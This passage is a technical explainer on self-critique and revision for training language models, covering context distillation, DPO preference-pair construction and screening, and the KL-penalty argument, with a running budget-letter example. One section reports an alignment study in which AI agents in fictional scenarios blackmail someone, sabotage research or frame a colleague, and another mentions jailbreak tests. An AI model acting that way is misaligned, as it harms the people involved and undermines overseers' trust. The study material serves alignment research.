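Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. With small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher for harmlessness. With large models, the two methods scored about the same, though revisions that followed a critique always scored slightly higher. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. The revision request already told the model to remove harmful content, and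 for a large model that seems to have been mostly enough. The researchers kept the critiques because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and may help with subtler harms.

The critique probably matters more for the budget letter. An instruction to remove harmful advice specifies what to look for in the text, but the model can't follow an instruction to report inconsistent figures until it has added up the lines. A critique lets it do this before it starts to rewrite.

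### What the revisions were for

According to Bai and colleagues, the main purpose of the supervised phase is to change the distribution of the model's responses, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and training. A model trained purely to be helpful would seldom sample a refusal with a considered explanation, much like a bandit algorithm that never draws its best arm. Fine-tuning on revisions makes such responses common enough for reinforcement learning to compare and improve them.

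In that next phase, the fine-tuned model writes two new responses to each harmful prompt, so the preference pairs contain no drafts or revisions from the supervised phase. Another model chooses the less harmful response according to a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture to supply the reward. They suspected that sampling the pairs from the fine-tuned model would help, because the preference model would learn from the kind of responses it would have to score.

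Human judges compared the models and found that, after the supervised phase, the model was less harmful than the purely helpful one but more harmful than one trained with human labels for harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than both. Fine-tuning on revisions had made harmless responses likely enough to appear in the model's own samples, and training on those samples produced much of the remaining improvement.

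Later descriptions of the method are often wrong. Hugging Face's guide *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) credits the Anthropic paper with making the revision the chosen response and the draft the rejected one. Bell and colleagues state that the original method used critique and revision only for reward modelling. Even Anthropic's later summary says that the supervised phase trains the model to critique and revise its responses. In the paper, an existing model critiques and revises when prompted, and training uses only the resulting text.

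The paper's results support fine-tuning on revisions and then learning preferences from fresh samples. Bai and colleagues did not train on pairs of drafts and revisions, so their results are not evidence that DPO can learn a rare behaviour from such pairs.

Other developers did so later. *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions*, a 2024 dataset of conversations in which a model plays both sides, pairs each corrected response with the original that broke a principle. Hugging Face had Mistral 7B revise its own responses, fine-tuned a model on half of the data, and ran DPO on draft-revision pairs from the other half. On ten harmful prompts, the model avoided undesirable content every time, both before and after DPO, while a baseline without the revisions avoided it five times. When Hugging Face added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safety training, the model avoided undesirable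 content five times out of ten, again both before and after DPO. DPO brought no visible gain over SFT, but ten prompts are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### Why a model can revise what it would not write

When a model revises its own draft, the draft and the revision come from the same parameters. Only the context differs. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the draft, $k$ the principle, $c$ the critique and $y'$ the revision. The model samples

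$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, k), \qquad y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, k, c).$$

A warning about the total can be very improbable given $x$ alone and quite likely once the context also contains a principle about figures and a critique that has added them up. Adding "check the arithmetic first" to the user's request works for the same reason. The loop differs in also showing the model a finished draft to inspect. SFT then minimises

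$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big],$$

in which the draft, principle and critique no longer appear. This loss is lowest when the policy gives each response to $x$ as often as the whole loop does. If 63% of the revised letters contain the warning, a policy that fitted the data perfectly would include it in 63% of its first attempts. Researchers call this transfer from a longer context to a shorter one context distillation.

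Bell and colleagues' experiments show that a model may be able to do much that it doesn't do unprompted. They wrote principles that ordinary training would not have taught, such as "Include a historical parallel from a non-Western context". GPT-4.1 then rated responses from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on how well they followed 12 such principles, on a scale from 1 to 5. The smaller model averaged 1.68 without the principles in its prompt and 4.55 with them. A round of self-critique and revision raised the average to 4.65.

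For GPT-4.1-mini, most of the improvement came from stating the principles, and revision mainly reduced the number of clear failures. The average rate at which its responses violated a principle fell from 7.7% to 3.5%. Revision helped Claude Haiku 3.5 much more, as it followed the stated principles less well at first. Its average score rose from 2.90 to 4.16, and its violation rate fell from 47.3% to 13.3%. Bell and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising violations in their responses than at avoiding them.

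They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised responses. The resulting model averaged 4.60 without any principles in its prompt. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on self-revisions can make a rare behaviour routine. DPO on 1,364 pairs of drafts and revisions raised the average only to 1.70.

This striking gap is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of training, because their settings differed. The learning-rate multiplier was 2 for SFT and 0.1 for DPO, and SFT made three passes through its data while DPO made two. The way the drafts were written may matter even more. The model writes them with the principles already in the prompt, so most pairs would have contrasted a good response with a slightly better one. Few would have shown the model what to change about the responses it gives without the principles in the prompt.

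### Revisers that know more than the policy

No principle can supply a fact the model lacks. Suppose the budget also applies a tax rate that changed after the policy's training data ended. The policy could check the rate against its memory and approve the outdated figure. A newer model, or one with a search engine, could correct it.

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar divide when Google's PaLM-2 models judged their own answers. On school mathematics, larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On questions that invite common misconceptions, models of every size did about as well as guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model with a false belief will rely on it again when it checks the answer, whereas a second look can catch a calculation error, such as the wrong total in the budget. These models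 are old and weren't trained as assistants, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems, but the explanation applies to models of any size.

The same study found that larger models were generally good at criticising the answers of smaller ones. This is the main argument for using a stronger reviser, but even a correct answer in the context may not be enough for a weak model to revise its own work. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text. Each model repairs its own failed attempt at reading a clock or solving a jigsaw, with a reference solution in view. With a short instruction that gave little guidance, an automatic checker accepted these shares of the revisions:

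| Model size | Clock reading | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The smallest model usually repeated its original reading of the clock. One response is to train the model to revise first, as *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) does before training it to give the improved answers directly. Another is to have a stronger model make the revisions, as *ReDraft* also does. When an outside expert model corrected only the errors in the smallest model's attempts, the corrected versions were far closer to the smallest model's style than the expert's own solutions were, though not as close as the smallest model's own revisions.

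A stronger reviser knows more, but its text is less familiar to the policy. If the policy cannot tell which tax rates are out of date, training on the reviser's corrections may also teach it to correct rates confidently whether or not it knows the right one. Training on corrections to the wrong total carries less of this risk, because the prompt contains everything needed to find the error.

The critic and the reviser can be different models. In the prompts from *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic returns a short list of required changes, and the reviser may use only that critique to improve the answer. A stronger model could write the list, and the policy could write the revision.

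### Small models that miss the fault or keep it

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, studied how the loop fails in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first made each model less likely to refuse through abliteration, which removes one direction from the model's activations, so that earlier safety training would not hide the loop's effect. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, 15 from each of six categories, then criticised and rewrote its answers.

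The two models based on Llama improved most. One of them, which had also learned from the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, removed all harmful content in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm when they criticised their own answers, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful response. Llama-3.1 often noticed the problem but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content.

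Both failures could occur with the budget letter. A critique might praise the letter's tone and ask for a stronger closing line, or a revision might advise the user to "check all figures before sending" while still giving the total as 42,800. The vague advice causes more trouble for a developer because a loosely written filter could count it as the wanted warning.

The models still had much of the relevant knowledge. After abliteration, Qwen2.5 answered 82.1% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly, down from 89.8%. But its score on a test of everyday moral judgment fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, because it almost always denied that anything was wrong. Abliteration had made the model a worse critic, so an unaltered Qwen2.5 might have done better. Chacón Menke and Tan also did not train a model on the revisions, so it is unclear how much the remaining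 faults would have affected a policy trained on them.

### A collapse on Llama 3-8B and a cleaner rerun

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran both phases with Llama 3-8B and used DPO in place of reinforcement learning. The model revised its own responses to harmful prompts, and Zhang used 10,000 of the resulting conversations for SFT. The fine-tuned model then answered each harmful prompt twice, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these pairs for DPO.

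The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response, fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality over two turns, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28.

The final model also showed signs of collapse. Some responses ended by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions and concluded that the model had learned the repetition from them. That is plausible, because SFT raises the probability of everything in a revision, including its defects. But Zhang did not test this by retraining the model without the emojis, and reported no scores for the model between SFT and DPO, so the contribution of each step is unclear. Each DPO pair contained two fresh samples, as in the Anthropic paper, so the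 collapse is not evidence for or against pairing drafts with their revisions.

*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later Stanford course project by Zhang, repeated the process with cleaned data. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and cut-off fragments from about 22,000 responses. Zhang instructed it not to add content or change how willing a response was to help. It cleaned the revisions before SFT, and then both responses in each pair before DPO.

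Training was stable. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen response rose from 31.6% to 67.6%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, fell only slightly, from 1.199 to 1.136. It would have fallen sharply if the model were collapsing onto a few repeated phrases.

However, the project reports no test of the finished model for safety, helpfulness or repetition, so it is still unknown whether cleaning prevented the collapse. The smooth training curves are weak evidence, because the project compares them to the healthy part of the original run's curves, and that run produced the model with the repeated goodbyes. There was also no run on uncleaned data with the same settings, and the new DPO dataset was almost twice as large, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of cleaning. Cleaning revisions before training is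 still sensible and takes little effort.

### How Anthropic uses revision in 2026

Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, a long document about its intended values and character, to produce training responses and to rank possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports numbers for the effect of revision. It uses fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of tests.

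The researchers first had the model respond to similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then had the model generate responses with added instructions about ethics and transparency, and deleted the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%. Every transcript in both datasets showed the right action, but the added instructions made the model more likely to explain the ethical reasons for it, which it had rarely done under ordinary sampling.

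Their most efficient dataset used conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude was instructed to follow the constitution and drafted a response. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow that section more closely. Fine-tuning on just 3 million tokens of these rewritten responses reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, even though the training conversations looked quite different from the tests. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%.

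Kutasov and colleagues generated their drafts with a prompt that already encouraged the right behaviour, but training on those drafts barely helped. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 3.5 also needed the revision step to follow its principles well, while GPT-4.1-mini mostly followed them once they were in its prompt. Revision may therefore add more when the instructions alone bring out less of the wanted behaviour in the draft. A model can fairly easily add a historical parallel on request, but it may need to review a complete draft to give sound advice on a hard dilemma. The budget letter is probably in between, because the warning is easy to write but the model has to check the sum first.

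## Choosing the rejected response and screening the pairs

Fine-tuning on revisions needs only the revised letter, but preference training also needs a rejected response. The developer has to choose that response and, because DPO learns from any difference between the two texts, check that they differ mainly in the intended way.

### Four kinds of pair

The simplest choice for the rejected response is the draft that was revised. If the revision adds one sentence about the wrong total and leaves the rest of the letter unchanged, the pair teaches the policy to add that sentence to a letter it would have written anyway.

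A stronger model can instead answer the user's request from scratch, with the policy's draft as the rejected response. If its answer points out the wrong total, the pair contains the warning. But the two models probably also open, organise and close a letter differently, so training on the pair teaches the policy to imitate the stronger model's habits along with the warning.

Developers can also make the rejected response by damaging a copy of a good answer. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) kept the opening steps of a correct mathematics solution and had the model continue from there at a rising temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until it reached a wrong answer. The loss covers only the steps after the shared opening, so the pair teaches the model where the reasoning went wrong. For the budget letter, developers would delete the warning. The two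 letters would then differ only in the warning, but someone has to write the good letter first. If a stronger model writes it, neither version resembles the policy's own letters.

In an older method, *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) prompted a model once for a harmless response and once for a harmful one, and marked the first as chosen without having a judge compare the two. They kept the wording of the prompts almost identical so that the responses would differ mainly in harmlessness. They then trained a preference model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B.

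When LLaMA-7B generated its own training pairs, human evaluators rated the resulting model above one trained on AI-judged pairs, by 5.88 to 3.12 for helpfulness and 5.62 to 3.38 for harmlessness. Yang and colleagues reason that two samples from the same prompt are often too similar for a weak judge to rank. When the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA generated the pairs, the lead shrank to 4.51 to 4.49 for helpfulness and 4.71 to 4.29 for harmlessness.

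These labels are only right if the model follows both instructions. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds a score for each pair because a model may misunderstand an instruction or happen to sample a response that doesn't follow it. The negative instruction can also produce faults that the policy doesn't have. A model told to hide the budget error might insist that the figures are correct, and learning to avoid that claim would do little to fix letters that don't mention the error.

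### The CLAIR comparison

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared pairs made by revision with other kinds of preference pair. They call their method CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model at the time, was both reviser and judge. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts, but filtering left about 29,000 pairs in each except the on-policy one.

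| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Token overlap | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the draft | Llama's draft | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer | Llama's draft | 24.35% | 1,607 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | The other answer | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers from other models | The other answer | 18.05% | 1,203 |

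Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens in both responses divided by the number in either. By this measure, a revision was only slightly closer to its draft than two separate Llama answers were to each other. The reviser's instructions were to improve the answer minimally and copy everything that needed no correction, but also to make it "more engaging". In the paper's example, GPT-4-turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and then adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

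D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the policy on each dataset with several losses. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which the policy scored 41.45% before this training. The table gives the largest change in score, in percentage points, for each combination of dataset and loss. APO-zero is a loss designed to raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's.

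| Dataset | SFT on chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Stronger Preferred | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| On-policy judge | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Off-policy judge | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 |

The most informative comparison is between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred. Both use Llama's drafts as the rejected responses and GPT-4-turbo's writing as the chosen ones, but GPT-4-turbo revised the drafts for CLAIR and wrote fresh answers for Stronger Preferred. Under APO-zero, the best loss for revisions, training on the revisions raised the model's score by up to 7.65 points, while training on the fresh answers lowered it by 1.70. Under DPO, the revisions raised it by 0.55 and the fresh answers lowered it by 5.00.

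SFT reversed the order, with a gain of 2.45 points when the policy learned to reproduce the fresh answers. The harm therefore came from contrasting those answers with Llama's drafts, not from the answers themselves. The paper lists identical SFT results for CLAIR and the on-policy dataset on this version of the test, which may be a copying error, but a second version with different questions gives the same ordering. On that version, SFT gained 5.05 points with fresh answers and 2.70 with revisions, while DPO lost 3.10 with fresh answers and gained 5.05 with revisions.

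All of these figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each pass through the data. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same test they report, so the figures are too optimistic. Averaged over all checkpoints on the first version of the test, training on revisions raised the score by 2.93 points with APO-zero and lowered it by 1.68 with DPO, while training on fresh answers lowered it by 2.72 and 6.94 respectively. Revisions still do better than fresh answers, but their DPO result is much weaker than the best checkpoint suggested.

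Revisions look even weaker when compared with ordinary on-policy pairs. Under DPO, on-policy pairs did better on the first version of the test and about equally well on the second. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, training on on-policy pairs raised the score by up to 7.63 points, and training on revisions raised it by up to 5.08. For general quality, this study gives a developer who uses plain DPO little reason to use revisions.

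The study doesn't test rare behaviours like the warning in the budget letter, which the policy's own samples almost never contain. About 4 of the 7.65 points that revisions gained came from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and accuracy on MMLU, another knowledge test, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The results are useful evidence about how to build a pair, but they don't show whether a pair can teach something the policy hardly ever does.

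### Why irrelevant differences do harm

A preference label applies to a whole response and doesn't show which sentence made it better. Working this out from many labelled pairs is a credit-assignment problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a minimal contrast makes it easier because fewer irrelevant differences could explain the label. They found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses moved in much the same way on CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, even though the resulting models performed very differently. They attribute the difference in performance to what the pairs contrasted.

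The arithmetic of the loss supports the argument. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each term depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the warning comes at the end of the letter, the terms before it are the same for both responses and cancel, so the loss depends only on the warning and on how each letter ends. If the warning comes first, the letter's terms no longer cancel exactly, because the same words follow different text. However, *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that the chosen response's own probability can fall when the two texts differ very little.

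Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

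The formula is only a rough guide here because a revision depends on its draft, but it shows how strongly DPO can amplify an accidental difference. Suppose that 50% of drafts and 60% of revisions end with "Warm regards", and that nothing else in the letters depends on the sign-off. The odds of this ending are 1 to 1 in the drafts and 1.5 to 1 in the revisions. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58, so the optimal policy would end about 98% of its letters this way. Training normally stops well before this point, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

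Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) produced this effect deliberately in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response, and trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The trained model averaged 81.1 headings per response and turned nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. DPO had trained the model to use more headings, and nothing in the pairs indicated how many were too many.

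*GAW-PO* (2026) addresses credit assignment in the loss. It compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, and protects rejected tokens whose gradients point the same way. A token's gradient here means the direction in which training on that token would move the model. This method may help when the text has already been collected, but it's usually simpler to avoid creating irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

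### When answers from different models make good pairs

Geng and colleagues also obtained good results without revisions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on new answers from two smaller Qwen 2.5 models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. Its average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, gave an average of 63.0.

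Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, a larger quality gap between chosen and rejected answers generally led to better results, until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers were far better than the policy's own and that training made both less likely.

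These results don't necessarily conflict with the CLAIR study. Two Qwen models probably write in similar styles, so quality may be the main difference between their answers, whereas GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct come from different developers. Huang and Goyal (2025) offer evidence for this explanation in *DCRM*. They always marked Gemma-2-9B's answer as chosen and Mistral-7B's as rejected. Training LLaMA-3.2-1B on these pairs lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 14.15% to 10.31%. The chosen answers consistently used more emojis and differed in other stylistic ways, and the trained model's output reflected these differences.

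Huang and Goyal then had a reward model relabel the same pairs. It favoured the Mistral answer in roughly 30% of them, and training on the new labels raised the win rate to 20.01%. Relabelling corrects pairs in which the supposedly stronger model wrote the worse answer, and it also weakens the link between one model's style and the chosen label. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, but both are reasons to check each revision instead of assuming the reviser improved the draft.

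Using more than one reviser could weaken the link further. In one set of experiments in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on data from a single pair of models improved seven benchmarks by 0.55% on average, while training on data from a larger collection of pairs improved them by 1.45%.

Researchers disagree about how much the rejected response matters. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helped little once they were as good as the policy's own. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes deliberately lowering the quality of rejected responses to widen the gap between them and the chosen ones. This data gave significantly better results than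 the data used for Olmo 3's predecessor.

For the budget letter, the chosen response has to contain the warning, and the rejected response should be about as good in other respects. Widening the gap in general quality by replacing the draft with a clumsy letter full of spelling mistakes would not help, because it would give DPO an easy difference to learn that has nothing to do with the total.

### When the answer needs a different structure

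Suppose the draft also assures the reader that the project fits within a limit of 45,000. A good response has to ask the user which figure is right and leave out the assurance until they answer. A reviser told to copy everything it can may keep the assurance and put a contradictory warning above it. The revision should differ a lot from the draft in this case, so a small edit distance would be a bad sign.

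Huang and Goyal measured the cost of treating similarity as a goal in itself. Their score for a pair is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward-model score, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference in log-probability under the reference model. A high score means that the chosen response is much better relative to how different the two texts are. They chose the highest-scoring pairs from existing samples of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and training on them raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 12.57% to 22.41%. When they ignored the reward difference and simply chose the most similar responses, the win rate reached only 14.81%.

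A developer can keep a large structural change but remove differences in style by having one model write both responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a related technique to test preference models. A language model first rewrites a response to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The paper compares the two rewritten versions, so side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

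For the harder budget letter, the reviser could write both the response that asks about the figures and an ordinary covering letter, in the same style, that ignores the discrepancy. The two would then differ only in whether they ask about it. But the rejected letter would no longer be one of the policy's own drafts, so training would do less to discourage the letters the policy writes. Writing both seems worthwhile only when the reviser's style is easy to detect.

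### Screening a batch of pairs

Screening starts by checking that the revision is better, because it may not be. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built six kinds of pair. In one kind, Yi-34B-Chat answered a question and then revised its answer when asked to improve it. On 200 of these pairs, GPT-4 preferred the revision only 55.5% of the time, and PairRM, a reward model, preferred it 50.5% of the time. In a sample this small, neither figure is clearly different from chance. Many of the revisions that lost were too long and detailed, perhaps because the first answer was already good enough.

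GPT-4 preferred the chosen response in 91.5% of pairs when the model writing the responses had first thought about how to write a good or a bad answer. A principle about checking figures gives a reviser more specific direction than a general request for improvement.

The judge also needs a specific question. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and AI judges on pairs that exaggerated length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority of human annotators in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the figure exceeded 50% on vagueness and jargon. A judge asked only to pick the better budget letter might therefore reward the advice to "check all figures before sending". It's safer to ask whether the response states that the lines add up to 48,200 and that the total is given as 42,800. A program can search for the two numbers, and a person can read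 a sample of the matches.

The next check removes revisions that changed nothing or only polished the wording. The developer should look at what changed rather than how much, because the common shortcut of discarding pairs whose texts overlap too much would remove the best pairs in the batch. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) describes dropping pairs with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, as well as pairs whose quality scores differ by less than 0.5. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If a revision only adds a 17-word warning to a 200-word letter, the usual version of the score is $2 \times 200 / (200 + 217)$, or 0.96, so the filter would discard the pair.

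Lengths need checking both within pairs and across the batch. *Olmo 3* limits the length difference to 100 tokens in ordinary chat pairs, and reports that controlling length during DPO made the model's answers substantially shorter but lowered its performance somewhat. A limit on each pair catches bloated revisions but misses small differences that always go in the same direction. If every chosen letter is 25 tokens longer than the rejected one, a policy can fit the data by writing longer letters, much as Geng and colleagues' model kept adding headings.

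In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) counter such shortcuts in reward models by adding ties. They pair two answers with an unrelated question that neither answers, and train the reward model to score them equally. Together with pairs that improve or damage one quality at a time, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, but the developer can add control pairs in which the shorter letter is better. In these pairs, the user's budget adds up correctly, the chosen response is a plain letter, and the rejected response is the same letter with a false warning. These pairs also train the policy when not to warn, although too many could discourage warnings altogether.

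To look for other shortcuts, the developer can delete the warning from each revision and train a small classifier to distinguish the remaining text from the original drafts. Both texts from a pair should go into the same set, training or test, so that the classifier isn't tested on a letter it saw in training. Accuracy near 50% on the test set means the classifier has found no consistent style difference. If accuracy is much higher, the words it relies on often show what to fix.

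Finally, the developer records how likely each response is under the policy. Two numbers are useful for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \ell_{\min} = \min_{t}\, \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The average $\bar{\ell}$ measures how familiar the response is as a whole, and the minimum $\ell_{\min}$ corresponds to its least expected token. The prompt $x$ must be the user's original request, without the critique or principle.

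### An invented batch

The following numbers are invented to show how the checks work together. A stronger model revises 200 covering letters, each for a user whose budget has a wrong total. Each draft has 260 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.50 per token and a minimum of about −4.8.

| What the revision does | Pairs | Tokens added | Average log-probability | Lowest token | Decision |
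|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the warning and changes little else | 96 | 25 | −0.56 | −9.2 | Keep |
| Adds the warning and expands the letter | 30 | 180 | −0.78 | −9.2 | Revise again |
| Advises the user to check all figures | 18 | 12 | −0.52 | −4.8 | Drop |
| Replaces 42,800 with 48,200 without comment | 12 | 0 | −0.53 | −8.0 | Drop |
| Polishes the wording | 24 | 5 | −0.62 | −5.5 | Drop |
| Returns the draft unchanged | 20 | 0 | −0.50 | −4.8 | Drop |

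The search for both figures finds 126 revisions with the warning. The developer sends the 30 expanded letters back with an instruction to leave everything but the warning as it was. Of these, 22 come back usable, which leaves 118 pairs.

All 118 chosen letters are longer than their drafts, so the developer adds 118 control pairs with correct budgets and false warnings of about 25 tokens. The longer letter is now better in exactly half of the pairs.

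With the warnings deleted, a classifier still distinguishes revisions from drafts with 81% accuracy. All the drafts end with "Kind regards", but the reviser changed this to "Warm regards" in 73 of the 118 letters. When a program restores the original sign-off, accuracy falls to 53%.

The log-probabilities show why an average isn't enough. Those of a draft's tokens sum to −130. The first token of the warning adds −9.2, a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the other 24 tokens add −0.8 each. If the probabilities in the rest of the letter stay the same, the total is −158.4 over 285 tokens, an average of −0.56. This average is closer to the draft's than the average for letters with polished wording is, even though the policy would almost never begin the warning.

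A very unlikely token isn't necessarily a good sign, since a letter that silently replaces the total also contains one. But the developer shouldn't discard pairs for containing one, because a cut-off at −7 would remove every letter with the warning and keep those that only advise the user to check all figures.

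## Why preference training can fail on responses the model would not write

Suppose a developer has a clean batch of pairs, each containing a draft covering letter and the same letter with a warning that the total is wrong. DPO can lower its loss on these pairs without making the model give the warning often, and some researchers argue that DPO cannot teach such a response at all.

### The argument from the KL penalty

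Models that answer questions about images often hallucinate, describing things that are not in the picture. A common remedy is to pair the model's answer with a corrected version from a person or a stronger model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO learns these corrections badly because the model was so unlikely to write them.

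They start from the definition of the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the trained policy gives a response some fixed probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the ratio of the two grows without limit. So does the KL penalty, which no finite reward can outweigh. The paper concludes that a policy trained towards this objective can "never" learn the response. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the same limit more carefully in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, writing that no finite reward can recover responses outside the reference model's support.

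This is correct when the reference probability is exactly zero, but a softmax never produces a zero. For a real model, the useful question is how large the penalty is. Let $p$ be the reference model's total probability of producing any response with the wanted behaviour, and let $q$ be the probability that the developer wants. The cheapest way to get from $p$ to $q$ is to scale up all the responses with the behaviour by one factor and scale down all the others by another. The divergence is then

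$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Raising the warning from 1 in 10,000 letters to 90% of them means a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the original model. A reward gap of about $9.2\,\beta$ was enough to bring a response this rare to half of all samples, and reaching 90% takes about $11.4\,\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gap is 1.14, which corresponds to a judge preferring the warning 76% of the time. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so even a behaviour that appears once in a trillion samples needs a gap of about 3, or a 95% preference. A judge who reliably prefers a rare behaviour can therefore easily supply a large enough reward to overcome the penalty.

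The paper adds to the confusion by defining a response as on-policy if its reference probability exceeds a small threshold. A 260-token draft that the policy wrote itself, with an average log-probability of −0.50 per token, has a probability below $10^{-56}$. Almost every long response is that improbable as an exact string. The combined probability of all the letters that contain a warning determines the penalty.

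Yang and colleagues also say that the problem arises only with DPO, and not with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that trains on fresh samples from the current policy. But PPO maximises the same penalised objective, so if the KL argument ruled out a response under DPO, it would rule it out under PPO too. PPO also has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. A reward model trained on edited letters might score the warning very highly, but the policy would still have to write one by chance, and the bandit with 1,000 arms failed at that step.

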